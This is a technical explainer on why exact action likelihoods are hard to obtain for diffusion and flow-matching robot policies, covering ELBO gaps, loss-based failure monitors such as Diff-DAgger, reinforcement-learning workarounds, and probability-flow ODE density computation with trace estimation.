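# Why likelihood-based uncertainty estimates are hard to obtain for diffusion robot policies

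## How diffusion policies choose actions, and why a monitor would want their likelihood

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that turns random noise into a short sequence of motor commands. It learns by imitating people. They steer the robot through a task while the system records their commands and the readings from its cameras and joint sensors, and training then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar commands in similar situations. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought the technique from image generation to robot control, using 90 to 250 demonstrations for each of four tasks on real robot arms. The term now also covers policies built on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that most large robot models now use, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026).

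Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a mug that it can grasp equally well from the left or the right. The policy receives an observation o, which consists of camera images, the positions of the joints and gripper and, in some policies, an instruction in words. It returns an action chunk a, which holds the commands for the next several time steps, all generated at once. The robot executes the first part of the chunk and then replans, meaning that it takes a new observation and generates a new chunk.

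*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) traces action chunking to ACT, another imitation policy from 2023. In the mug example, a policy that drew each command separately could start towards the left side, then draw a command from the right-hand approach, and keep switching, so the arm would jitter between two workable plans. Executing a chunk of actions keeps the arm on one plan, but the robot reacts late if it executes too many steps before replanning. Chi and colleagues found that eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) had their real robots finish all 50 actions of a chunk before taking a new observation, which is about 1.7 seconds of motion at 30 commands per second.

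### A policy that can state its own probabilities

The simplest policy with a usable probability is a Gaussian one. For each value in the chunk the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the robot draws its command from the bell curve they define. The likelihood p(a|o) is the height of that curve at the action: the probability density that the policy assigns to a, given o. Its logarithm takes one line of arithmetic for each value:

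log p(a|o) = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²) − log σ − ½ log 2π

For a chunk of many values, if the policy treats them as independent, the terms simply add up.

Let the action be a single number, the sideways distance in centimetres between the gripper and the centre of the mug. Suppose at first that every demonstrator grasped from the right, at 5 cm, with a scatter of half a centimetre. The policy learns μ = 5 and σ = 0.5. A command of 5.2 cm then has a log-likelihood of −0.3 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and a command of 3 cm has −8.2. Under the policy, 3 cm is about 2,750 times less probable than 5.2 cm, and a safety program could calculate this with very little computation.

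If half of the demonstrators instead grasp from the left, at −5 cm, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5 cm. Its most probable command drives the gripper into the mug. The log-density is −2.5 nats at the collision and −3.0 at either correct grasp, so the likelihood is still easy to compute but now ranks the collision above both grasps. In the distribution of the demonstrations, the log-density is −0.9 nats at each grasp and about −50 in the middle. Plain regression, which outputs one action and minimises squared error, has the same problem because with enough data it converges on the average of the demonstrated actions.

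A mixture of Gaussians can represent two grasps and still have a formula for the density, but someone has to choose the number of components beforehand, which is hard to do well for long chunks. Chi and colleagues tested a simulated task called Push-T, where a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, from a state in which the tool could go round either side of the block. A mixture policy went round one side more often than the other. Their diffusion policy went round each side about equally often and didn't switch sides during an attempt. Across 15 tasks, the diffusion policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9 percent.

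The ability to keep the two grasps apart probably doesn't explain why diffusion policies outperform regression policies, or at least leaves much of the advantage unexplained. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) gave regression policies the same network architectures as flow-matching policies and compared them on 28 benchmarks. The flow-matching policies were more than 5 percent better on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand high precision. At the symmetric state in Push-T, their sampled actions formed a single cluster. Replacing the sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the score only from 0.97 to 0.95, though averaging should have ruined performance if the samples had formed two clusters. The researchers do confirm that regression collapses to the middle on data that truly has two modes. Their explanation for the benchmark results is that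 a few hundred demonstrations, spread over a very high-dimensional space of observations, rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same scene.

There is also evidence that diffusion policies drop options that the demonstrators used. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that standard training suppresses some of the demonstrated ways of doing a task and, on tasks with four of them, loses some completely. Changing how noise was assigned to training actions restored all four, but success fell from 100 to 93 percent at placing a shoe and from 87 to 73 percent at rotating a QR code. This matters for using p(a|o) as a safety signal, because p(a|o) reflects what the policy learned, which can differ from what people demonstrated. If training has lost the left-hand grasp, the policy gives it a tiny density even if many people demonstrated it.

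### Generating a chunk from noise

The original recipe, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model or DDPM, starts by spoiling good data. The training program takes a recorded chunk, adds Gaussian noise at a randomly chosen level k, and adjusts a network ε so that it predicts the added noise from the spoiled chunk, the observation and k. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an action, the policy draws a chunk of pure noise, A^K, and applies the following update, with k counting down from K to 1:

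A^(k−1) = α · (A^k − γ · ε(o, A^k, k) + fresh noise)

Each pass removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little new noise. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the size of the new noise. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels, but with a faster sampler they needed only 10 passes on the real robot, which took 0.1 seconds in total on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

The predicted noise points in the direction in which the log-density of the noisy action falls fastest, so the network learns the gradient of that log-density, up to scale. Chi and colleagues present this as an advantage over older energy-based policies, which write the density as p(a|o) = exp(−E(o, a)) / Z(o). The network supplies the energy E, and Z is the integral of the numerator over every possible action, which nobody can compute exactly for a long chunk. Poor estimates of Z made those policies unstable to train. Because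 Z does not depend on a, it vanishes from the gradient of log p with respect to a, and a diffusion policy never evaluates it in training or sampling. The gradient gives the direction in which an action becomes more likely, but not the likelihood itself.

Flow matching replaces the noisy countdown by a smooth movement. Flow time s runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished action. In training, the program draws noise z and a demonstrated chunk a, blends them into x = (1 − s)·z + s·a, and trains a network v(x, s, o), the velocity field, to predict the direction a − z. (SmolVLA's published formula has the opposite sign, noise minus action, so its arrows point back towards the noise.) Many pairs of noise and action pass through the same blended point, and the network learns the average of their directions. Generation starts at a random z and takes N short straight steps, known as Euler steps:

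x(s + 1/N) = x(s) + (1/N) · v(x(s), s, o)

With the observation included, the whole loop looks like this:

```
observation o  --->  steers every step
                           |
                           v
noise (s = 0)  --->  N small moves along v(x, s, o)  --->  chunk (s = 1)

|
new observation  <---  robot executes the first actions  <-----+
```

With two grasps at exactly −5 and +5, the ideal velocity field for the mug has a formula, so one can follow the steps by hand. In a ten-step run from z = 0.3, the first step moves x slightly inwards, to 0.27, because at s = 0 the field points at the average of the two grasps, the centre of the mug. After that, the field gives more weight to the nearer grasp, so x moves to 0.33, 0.59 and 1.18, and then in a straight line to 5. A start at −0.3 ends at −5 in the same way. The only randomness is in the initial draw, so a flow-matching policy with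 this sampler always produces the same chunk from the same noise and observation, whereas the DDPM update adds new noise during sampling.

Many current robot policies use action heads of this kind. In *π0* (2024), a large vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, generates the chunk by flow matching. The expert has 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. Its successor, *π0.5* (2025), keeps this design and plans 50 actions ahead. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, plans 16. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same blend of noise and action, and the same Euler steps, for the later version N1.5. SmolVLA, an open model from Hugging Face with 450 million parameters, generates its 50 actions in 10 steps.

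The chunk is therefore a point in a space whose dimension D is the number of actions times the number of values per action. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty estimates on two of these policies, a version of π0.5 that plans 10 actions (D = 70) and SmolVLA, which plans 50 (D = 350). Both use seven values per action. Much of what is easy in the mug example, where D = 1, is harder at D = 350.

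### What a monitor would do with the number

A runtime monitor computes a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, define the task as labelling an attempt "ok" or "failure" at every time step, as early as possible, using only the states and actions so far. They set the threshold using successful attempts, because the failures that matter may not have happened yet. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, places such monitors among the mechanisms that operate around a policy without changing it. Such a monitor can use only what the policy already computes, or what it can extract with a tolerable amount of extra computation.

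A monitor that could compute log p(a|o) could evaluate each chunk before the arm moves and stop the robot if the value is too low. Because the policy drew the chunk from its own distribution, most chunks will look ordinary by this test, which mainly catches the occasional draw from the gap between two grasps or from a far tail. A more interesting use is to score an action that the policy did not just draw. Suppose the arm is halfway to the right side of the mug when the policy receives a new observation. The monitor can compute how probable the rest of the old plan is under the new distribution. If that probability is very low, the policy has changed plans, which is the kind of erratic behaviour that Agia and colleagues set out to catch. They compare batches of sampled actions instead, because evaluating the densities would require integrating over the intermediate denoising steps.

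The monitor could also measure how spread out the whole distribution is, regardless of which action the policy chose. The standard measure is entropy, the average of −log p(a|o) over actions drawn from the policy. High entropy means that no action stands out. The entropy is 0.73 nats with the grasp only on the right and 1.42 nats with both grasps. The difference is log 2, the entropy of a fair coin toss. Computing entropy this way also requires the log-likelihood of every sampled action.

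That coin toss is harmless, so entropy alone is a poor warning signal because it can be high when nothing is wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the data itself. People grasp the mug from both sides, and more demonstrations would not reduce that spread. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, and the right demonstrations would reduce it. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues describe it as how much predictions vary across network weights that are all consistent with the training data.

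Suppose we train many copies of the policy on the same demonstrations from different random initializations. For the familiar mug, every copy gives both grasps equal weight, so each copy has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and so does the pooled distribution of all copies. For a vessel whose shape appears in no demonstration, half of the copies might choose the left grasp and half the right, each with an entropy of only 0.73 nats, while the pooled distribution again has 1.42. Römer and colleagues use the standard decomposition, in which the pooled entropy is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the single copies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic. The epistemic part is zero for the mug and 0.69 nats for the vessel. A monitor should therefore flag the vessel, but if it had access to only one copy, it would measure a lower entropy for the vessel than for the mug and wrongly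 treat the vessel as the safer case.

Although a likelihood would leave some problems unsolved even if it were easy to compute, each of these scores, in its textbook form, is built from log p(a|o), which a Gaussian policy gives in closed form. A diffusion policy can sample a hundred action chunks from p(a|o), but it doesn't output the value of p(a|o) for any of them.

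## Why the probability of an action is hidden in the denoising steps

A DDPM policy builds its action chunk in K random updates, and many different sequences of half-denoised chunks can end in the same finished chunk a. Let a path be one such sequence, from the pure noise A^K down to A^0 = a. The likelihood of a is the density of all the paths that end there, added up:

p(a|o) = ∫ p(A^K) · p(A^(K−1)|A^K, o) · … · p(a|A^1, o) dA^1 … dA^K

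Each factor under the integral is easy to compute. The first is a standard Gaussian. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) writes each later factor as a Gaussian too, with a mean computed from the network's noise prediction and a variance σ_k² set by a fixed schedule. Each has the same density formula as a Gaussian policy.

The integral has no closed form because the mean of each step is the output of a neural network applied to the previous noisy chunk. If that output were linear in its input, the chain of Gaussians would give another Gaussian, and the integral would have a closed form. Numerical integration on a grid is also infeasible. With 10 steps and a chunk dimension of D = 70, the integral runs over 700 variables, so even two grid points per variable would require 2^700 evaluations.

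The obvious alternative is to use Monte Carlo, running the policy many times down to A^1, computing the density that the last step gives to a in each run, and averaging the results. The average converges to the correct density, but very slowly when the action has many values. Suppose the means of the last step vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 in every value, independently, and the last step adds noise with σ = 0.1. For an action that is a single number in the middle of the distribution, about 600 runs give the density with a typical error of 10 percent. For D = 70, the same accuracy takes more than 10^61 runs, because a run contributes only if all 70 values land close to a. Neighbouring commands in a real chunk resemble each other, which lowers the number of runs needed, though probably not to one a robot could carry out. With a realistic number of runs, nearly all land too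 far from a to contribute, and the estimate is near zero for good and bad actions alike.

### The density of one path

A monitor can record the denoising path that the policy took and multiply the easily computed densities of its steps. This gives the exact density of that path, but not of the action, which many paths can reach. Suppose 100 paths lead to action A, each with a probability of 0.005, and a single path leads to action B, with a probability of 0.1. The policy chooses A half of the time and B a tenth of the time, but path probability ranks B first because the path to B is 20 times more probable than any one path to A.

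In logarithms, the path's density is the quantity we want plus a second term:

log p(path|o) = log p(a|o) + log p(path|a, o)

The second term measures how typical this path is among all paths that end in a. It is log 0.01 for A and zero for B.

With a standard DDPM the situation is worse than in this toy example. The policy forms each new chunk by adding σ_k times a random Gaussian vector ξ to the mean, so the log-density of the step that it has just taken is

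−½‖ξ‖² − D log σ_k − (D/2) log 2π

The mean cancels out, so if the schedule fixes the σ_k, the score of a freshly sampled path depends only on the random numbers the program drew and carries no information about the observation or the network. For 10 steps and D = 70, its standard deviation across runs on the same scene is about 20 nats. A monitor that applied a threshold to this score would raise alarms at random.

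### A lower bound and its gap

Most runs of the policy miss a, so it makes sense to start from a and construct only paths that end there. The training procedure already does this when it spoils a recorded chunk with noise. Let x stand for all the noisy chunks A^1 to A^K, and let q(x|a) be the distribution that the noising process gives them. One can then average over q:

ELBO(a|o) = average over q of [ log p(a, x|o) − log q(x|a) ]

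Both terms are sums of Gaussian log-densities. To see what this average has to do with the likelihood, split p(a, x|o) into p(a|o) · p(x|a, o). The first factor doesn't depend on x and comes out of the average, which leaves

ELBO(a|o) = log p(a|o) − KL( q(x|a) ‖ p(x|a, o) )

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only if they agree, so the evidence lower bound (ELBO) can never exceed the log-likelihood. The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood compares two distributions over the noisy paths that connect to a finished chunk a. One comes from the noising process that the programmers chose, and the other from the paths by which the learned denoiser would have arrived at a. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge et al., 2025) uses the same decomposition for robot policies.

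In the toy example, the gap can make the less likely action rank first. If q spreads evenly over all 100 paths to A, the gap is zero and the bound equals the exact value, log 0.5. If q spreads evenly over only ten of them, the gap is log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the bound on A's probability drops to 0.05. B has only one path and therefore no gap, so its bound stays at 0.1 and B again ranks first.

The gap between the bound and the true negative log-likelihood can vary with the observation, because p(x|a, o) depends on it. A constant gap would not harm a monitor, since it would shift every score equally, but a varying gap can change which action looks more probable. Suppose the upper bounds on the negative log-likelihood of the chosen action in two scenes are 2.0 and 2.3 nats. The first action looks more probable, but if the gaps are 0.1 and 0.6, the true values are 1.9 and 1.7, so the second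 is more probable.

The gap between the estimated and true likelihood should be small where the policy has had plenty of training data, because training pushes the denoiser towards reversing the noising process there. Training does not limit the gap on unfamiliar observations. A larger gap may even help an alarm by making a strange scene score worse, in which case the score would work partly because it estimates the likelihood poorly.

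Averaging the ratio p(a, x|o)/q(x|a) over many noised paths before taking the logarithm can remove the gap. But the number of paths needed grows roughly exponentially with the gap, so this is practical only where the gap is already small.

### From the bound to the training loss

The bound splits into one term for each noise level, and each term measures the divergence between two Gaussians. If the Gaussians have the same variance, this divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Since the denoiser's mean depends on its noise prediction, each term becomes a weight times the squared error of that prediction. McAllister and colleagues rely on a proof by Kingma and Gao that the loss with the right weights equals −ELBO + c, where c doesn't depend on the network's parameters.

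The usual noise-prediction loss replaces those weights by one. How much this changes depends on the noise schedule, and for the straight blend of flow matching, x = (1 − s)·z + s·a, one can work it out. The bound multiplies the squared noise error by 1/(s(1 − s)). An error in the predicted noise is s times the corresponding error in the velocity, which gives

−ELBO(a|o) = average over s and z of [ s/(1 − s) · ‖v(x, s, o) − (a − z)‖² ] + c

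The weight is 1/9 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9. The bound counts a velocity error near the finished action 81 times as heavily as an equal error near the noise, while the ordinary flow-matching loss counts both the same. In the mug example, the early errors concern which side to grasp from, and the late ones the last fraction of a centimetre. Two monitors described as thresholding "the diffusion loss" can therefore be sensitive to quite different mistakes.

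The choice also matters in training. When McAllister and colleagues used these losses for reinforcement learning on ten simulated control tasks, measuring the error on the noise gave an average reward of 759, and measuring it on the velocity gave 665. They suspect the noise error is easier to handle because its scale doesn't change with the scale of the actions. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) studies the weights as a separate design choice. It separates the shape of the weighting from its overall size, since two weightings with the same total can produce losses of different magnitude.

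A program that computes the loss must draw s and z at random, so it scores the same chunk differently each time unless it reuses its draws. In experiments by McAllister and colleagues, the average reward rose from 692 with one draw per action to 731 with four and 759 with eight. The standard errors were around 50, so the trend is plausible but not certain.

### Diff-DAgger: the loss as a call for help

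*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses this loss as a working uncertainty signal. In DAgger (dataset aggregation) methods, a robot practises, an expert corrects it, and the corrections go into the training set. In the robot-gated version, the robot decides when to call the expert. This decision is usually based on how much the actions of several trained policies differ, but that measure can be misleading where the demonstrations split between routes. Lee and colleagues built a two-dimensional navigation task in which the demonstrations pass a circle on either side. Where the routes divide, the policies' actions differed widely even though the demonstrations covered that point well. The diffusion loss stayed low there and rose far from the demonstrated routes.

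The entropy figures for the mug suggest why. With a perfect network and the bound's weights, the average loss over the policy's own chunks equals the entropy of its actions, up to a constant. A second grasp adds 0.69 nats to that entropy, however far apart the two grasps are, but it raises the variance of the actions about a hundredfold, from 0.25 to just over 25 square centimetres. With equal weights on the velocity errors, the loss has less of an advantage over variance, because the extra loss grows in proportion to the distance between the grasps. Lee and colleagues trained their networks to predict a mixture of noise and action, which implies a different weighting again, so their score is related to the bound but not equal to it.

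Their procedure has four steps:

1. The policy generates a chunk for the current observation.
2. The program noises that chunk 512 times, with random noise at random levels, and averages the network's losses.
3. It compares the average with the losses of the training examples, computed in the same way. The threshold is the 0.99 quantile, or 0.9 for one task with two kinds of expert.
4. If the loss exceeds the threshold at two consecutive decisions (one in the single-expert pushing task), the expert takes over and finishes the attempt.

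After a set number of interventions the program retrains the policy and recomputes the threshold.

To test whether the signal predicts failure, Lee and colleagues trained policies with a target success rate of roughly 50 percent and let each make 100 attempts at simulated tasks without help. The tasks were stacking cubes, pushing a T-shaped block and plugging in a charger. For one version of the pushing task, one expert demonstrated turning the block clockwise and another demonstrated turning it counter-clockwise. They compared the signal with Ensemble-DAgger, which measures the disagreement among five policies, and ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of risk. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of failed attempts that the method flagged and the second is the percentage of successful attempts that it did not flag.

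| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88 / 77 | 81 / 31 | 95 / 21 |
| Pushing, one expert | 83 / 92 | 100 / 11 | 100 / 2 |
| Pushing, two experts | 100 / 52 | 29 / 90 | 58 / 66 |
| Plugging | 68 / 82 | 22 / 27 | 26 / 31 |

In the two-expert task, the ensemble missed 71 percent of the failures. Lee and colleagues suspect that the diverging plans in the training data had made it insensitive to truly new situations. Diff-DAgger missed none, but it also interrupted almost half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Such interruptions are tolerable if they only lead to an extra demonstration, but much less so if the robot has to get work done. The plugging results need some caution, because overall accuracy must lie between the two percentages in a cell, and the reported accuracies of 37 percent for Ensemble-DAgger and 21 percent for ThriftyDAgger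 do not.

Policies trained on the corrections that Diff-DAgger collected also performed better. On plugging from camera images, success reached 84 percent, against 49 percent for plain imitation with the same number of demonstrations. On a real arm, with 20 attempts per task, success rose from 60 to 80 percent for stacking and from 80 to 95 percent for loading bread into a toaster. The 512 evaluations needed to score a chunk fit in one batch, and producing and checking an action took about a quarter of the time that the five-policy ensemble needed.

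Khanal, A V and Rana (2026) later compared the methods in *DISEIL*, giving each 20 new demonstrations and measuring success on fresh starting positions in simulation. On Push-T from images, Diff-DAgger reached 89.0 percent and the best older DAgger method reached 83.2. Its lead was only 84.2 to 83.0 on opening a door from images, and it had no lead on lifting a cube. These figures measure the policy after retraining, so they are indirect evidence about the alarm. Khanal and colleagues use the same rule to mark where a failure begins, and their own method did slightly better than Diff-DAgger by choosing which kind of failure to demonstrate next. They object to such scores because a high loss in one state doesn't show whether two failures share a cause.

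### How reinforcement learning manages without the likelihood

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and reward, and its standard method for robots, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), seems to need p(a|o) directly. After each round of trials, PPO computes the ratio p_new(a|o)/p_old(a|o), the factor by which an update has changed the probability of an action. It raises this ratio for actions that turned out better than expected, lowers it for worse ones, and clips it to keep the update small. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) concludes that PPO can't be applied directly to a diffusion policy because this likelihood is missing. Robots can still learn through several methods that work around the problem.

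Ren and colleagues' method, DPPO, treats each denoising step as a separate decision and the initial noise as part of the environment. The reward arrives after the last step, and PPO uses the ratio of the Gaussian step densities, which are easy to compute. McAllister and colleagues note that using 10 to 50 denoising steps makes the chain of decisions 10 to 50 times longer, so it is harder to work out which decision earned the reward. Ren and colleagues reduce this difficulty by training only the last few steps.

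A flow-matching policy with plain Euler steps adds no noise, so the density of each step is an infinitely narrow spike and there is nothing to put into a ratio. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReinFlow*, solve this by training a small second network that injects Gaussian noise at every step. The joint density of the path is then exact, even with a single denoising step. They state plainly that it isn't the density of the final action, and prove that the policy gradient is correct anyway. The reason is an identity that holds for any sum over paths:

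∇ log p(a|o) = average of ∇ log p(path|o) over the paths that end in a

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. A single path gives the wrong value for log p(a|o), but the gradients from the paths to a average to the correct gradient. Similarly, the path ratio averaged over the old policy's paths to a equals p_new(a|o)/p_old(a|o). A monitor can't benefit from this because it needs the value of log p(a|o), not its gradient. Zhang and colleagues also discard the noise network after training, so the path density is no longer available.

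Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), the method of McAllister and colleagues, ignores the sampling path and uses the flow-matching loss L of the action under both versions of the policy:

ratio = exp( L_old(a|o) − L_new(a|o) )

Both losses use the same random draws. If L uses the bound's weights, the constant c cancels, and the result is the true likelihood ratio times exp(gap_old − gap_new). *ReFPO* (2026) gives the same justification, and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) describes the ratio as a surrogate for policy change that differs from the exact ratio.

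In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried 27 combinations of settings for FPO on simulated walking robots and couldn't make it stable. Their revised version clips the ratio separately for each random draw. When training a policy from scratch, it also penalises sharp increases in the loss of bad actions, which they think keeps the gap from drifting. The revised version trained walking and motion-tracking policies that worked on two real humanoids, and it outperformed their two implementations of DPPO at fine-tuning manipulation policies. Yi and colleagues conclude that effective reinforcement learning with flow policies doesn't need explicit densities.

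*SAC Flow* is closer to what a monitor would want, because its parent algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, needs the value of log p(a|o) itself and not just a comparison between two versions of the policy. Soft Actor-Critic uses that value to reward the policy for keeping its entropy high. In *SAC Flow*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write down the same integral over intermediate actions as above, then add noise to the flow and use the joint density of the whole path in place of the integral's value. They argue that this substitution only shifts a baseline and hardly affects learning. Their policies outperformed strong comparison methods by up to 130 percent.

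But good returns don't show that the term measures the entropy of the actions. The entropy of a path with Gaussian steps is the sum of the entropies of its steps, which depend only on the size of the noise. If the noise level is fixed, as SAC Flow permits, the path entropy is the same for a mug with one demonstrated grasp as for a mug with two, although the entropies of the actions differ. Only the correction for squeezing actions into the robot's limits still varies with the action. *PrT-Flow* (Sun and Tan, 2026) gives these stand-ins as the motive for its invertible policy, which computes the final density as it samples.

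### Two policies on one action, or one policy on two scenes

PPO compares two versions of a policy on the same action and observation, which cancels most of the error in these substitutes. Suppose an update lowers the bound on the negative log-likelihood from 2.0 to 1.9 nats while the gap between the bound and the true value grows from 0.10 to 0.12. The true value then falls from 1.90 to 1.78. FPO computes a ratio of 1.11 instead of the correct 1.13, so the optimiser moves in the right direction by nearly the right amount. Clipping discourages updates large enough to change the gap much. If an update still goes wrong, rewards from the next round of trials can correct it.

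A monitor has to score the familiar mug and the unfamiliar vessel on the same scale. Both the observations and the actions differ, so the gaps may not be close. c doesn't depend on the network's parameters, but it can still differ between actions. In the example with bounds of 2.0 and 2.3 nats, the gaps differed by 0.5 nats, which was 25 times the drift in the update above and enough to reverse the ranking. Diff-DAgger sets its threshold from training losses, which corrects for the average gap on familiar data but not for the gap in the robot's current scene. No reward is available to reveal the mistake before the arm moves.

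The sum over paths arises because sampling adds noise at each step. When a flow-matching policy takes its steps without noise, normally only one path leads from a starting point to a given action chunk. The chunk's density then depends on the density of the starting noise at that point and on how much the flow stretches or compresses the surrounding space along the path. One can compute this change by solving a differential equation.

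## Computing the density with a differential equation

Published statements about this calculation seem to contradict each other. *Score-Based Generative Modeling Through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed how to compute the log-likelihood "to any accuracy" for image models. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) calls the likelihood unknown for diffusion and flow-matching policies, and its failure detector, FIPER, estimates an entropy from a batch of sampled chunks instead. In a 2026 paper on flow-based generalist policies, Römer and colleagues from the same group write that the calculation is possible in principle but "prohibitively expensive in high dimensions".

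Each statement is correct for the case it concerns. Song and colleagues evaluated finished images offline, with a solver that could take as many steps as needed. FIPER has to produce a score at every decision while the robot is moving, and policies normally return actions without densities. The 2026 paper objects to the amount of computation. Some of the policies it covers generate future observations together with the actions, which can make D far larger than the 70 or 350 of an action chunk.

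### How a flow changes the density

For a policy that outputs a single value, an Euler step of size h moves a point from x to x + h·v(x, s, o). If two starting noises are a tiny distance δ apart, the step changes that distance to δ(1 + h·v′), where v′ is the slope of the velocity field at x. Any point that starts between the two also ends between them, so the interval holds the same probability after its length changes. If the step halves the distance, the density there doubles.

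With D values, the slope becomes the Jacobian J, a D-by-D matrix in which the entry in row i and column j measures how the velocity of value i changes with value j. The step multiplies small volumes around x by |det(I + hJ)|, where I is the identity matrix. The density changes by the inverse factor:

log p(after) = log p(before) − log |det(I + hJ)|

For a very small h, the log-determinant is approximately h times the trace of J, the sum of its diagonal entries. This trace is the divergence of v. (At a single flow time, it is also a measure of how spread out the possible actions are.) Adding up ever more and ever smaller steps gives the change-of-variables formula for a flow:

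log p(a|o) = log N(z; 0, I) − ∫₀¹ div v(x(s), s, o) ds

Here z is the noise from which the path to a begins, and N(z; 0, I) is its density under the standard Gaussian.

For the mug with only right-hand grasps, centered at 5 cm with a scatter of 0.5 cm, the ideal flow maps the noise z to 5 + 0.5z. The command of 5.2 cm starts at z = 0.4, where the log-density is −1.0 nats. The flow halves all distances, so the integral is log 0.5, or −0.69. Subtracting it gives −1.0 + 0.69 = −0.31 nats, which matches the value from the Gaussian formula.

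The integral changes the log-density much more when people grasp the mug from both sides. The path to the centre of the mug starts at z = 0, the most probable noise value, with a log-density of −0.9. But the flow pulls the points around z = 0 apart, towards the two grasps. The divergence along this path adds up to about +49, so the log-density of the collision is about −50 nats.

A DDPM policy has no velocity field of this kind, but one can build it from what the network has learned. Let t measure time in the direction of noising, so that t = 1 − s. In a short time dt, the noising process shifts a chunk by f(x, t)·dt and adds Gaussian noise with variance g(t)²·dt. The density of the noised chunks then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation:

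∂p/∂t = −∇·(f p) + ½ g² ∇·∇p

The first term describes the points that f carries along, and the second describes the spreading due to the noise. Since ∇p equals p·∇log p, the two terms combine into one:

∂p/∂t = −∇·[ (f − ½ g² ∇log p) p ]

Points that move with the velocity f − ½ g² ∇log p, without any noise, obey exactly this equation. A random process and a deterministic one therefore have the same density at every moment. In the direction of generation the sign changes, and the velocity field becomes

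v = ½ g² ∇log p − f

Song and colleagues call the resulting equation of motion the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). It can be used with a trained DDPM policy without retraining, because the noise-prediction network already supplies ∇log p up to a known factor. *FLAG* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with flow policies, lists exact log-densities as an advantage of these policies over diffusion models, where they are typically unavailable. The probability flow ODE removes most of that difference, but it describes the DDPM policy accurately only under conditions that the policy's usual sampler doesn't meet.

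The policy can score its own sample with little extra bookkeeping, because the program has just drawn the starting noise z and can add up the divergence while it moves x towards the finished chunk. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (Jutras-Dubé, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by integrating one extra number alongside the sample. A chunk from elsewhere, such as the rest of an old plan, comes without a starting noise, so the program has to follow the velocity field backwards from s = 1 to s = 0 to find z, adding up the divergence on the way.

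### The price of the trace

The programs that train neural networks can multiply the Jacobian J by any vector, and each product takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the network. However, they don't return the trace directly. Multiplying J by (1, 0, 0, …) gives the first diagonal entry along with the rest of its row or column, multiplying by (0, 1, 0, …) gives the second, and so on. In a textbook on generative models, Lu (2026) states that computing a full Jacobian takes D backpropagation passes.

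A policy with 10 steps evaluates its network 10 times to generate a chunk. Computing the exact divergence adds 700 Jacobian products for D = 70 and 3,500 for D = 350. This is manageable for toy problems, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) computes the exact trace for its low-dimensional example. For larger problems, researchers almost always use a random estimate that Hutchinson published around 1990.

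The estimate uses a random vector ε, known as a probe. In the Rademacher version, every entry of ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The program computes εᵀJε, which one can multiply out:

εᵀJε = Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ εᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jᵢⱼ εᵢ εⱼ

Every εᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is the trace. In the second sum, each product εᵢεⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so the sum averages to zero over many probes. A single Jacobian product therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the trace, however large D is. Averaging over enough probes makes the random error arbitrarily small, which is why Song and colleagues say "to any accuracy".

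The number of probes needed depends on the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries. For a symmetric Jacobian, the variance of one Rademacher estimate is 2·Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jᵢⱼ². If D = 70 and all off-diagonal entries are 0.1, so that each value in the chunk weakly influences every other, the variance is 2 · 70 · 69 · 0.01 = 96.6 and the standard deviation is about 9.8. Each of the ten steps contributes a tenth of its estimate to the integral, so with a fresh probe at every step, the log-likelihood has a random error of about 3.1 nats. Using 40 probes per step reduces the error to 0.5 nats but requires 400 products.

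Common practice makes this error larger. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that programs usually keep the same probe for an entire solve so that the integrand stays consistent along the path. The errors of successive steps then no longer cancel. If the Jacobian in the example didn't change between steps, a single probe would leave an error of 9.8 nats instead of 3.1. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling*, also fix their random vectors during the integration and warn that the variance of Hutchinson's estimate accumulates along the way.

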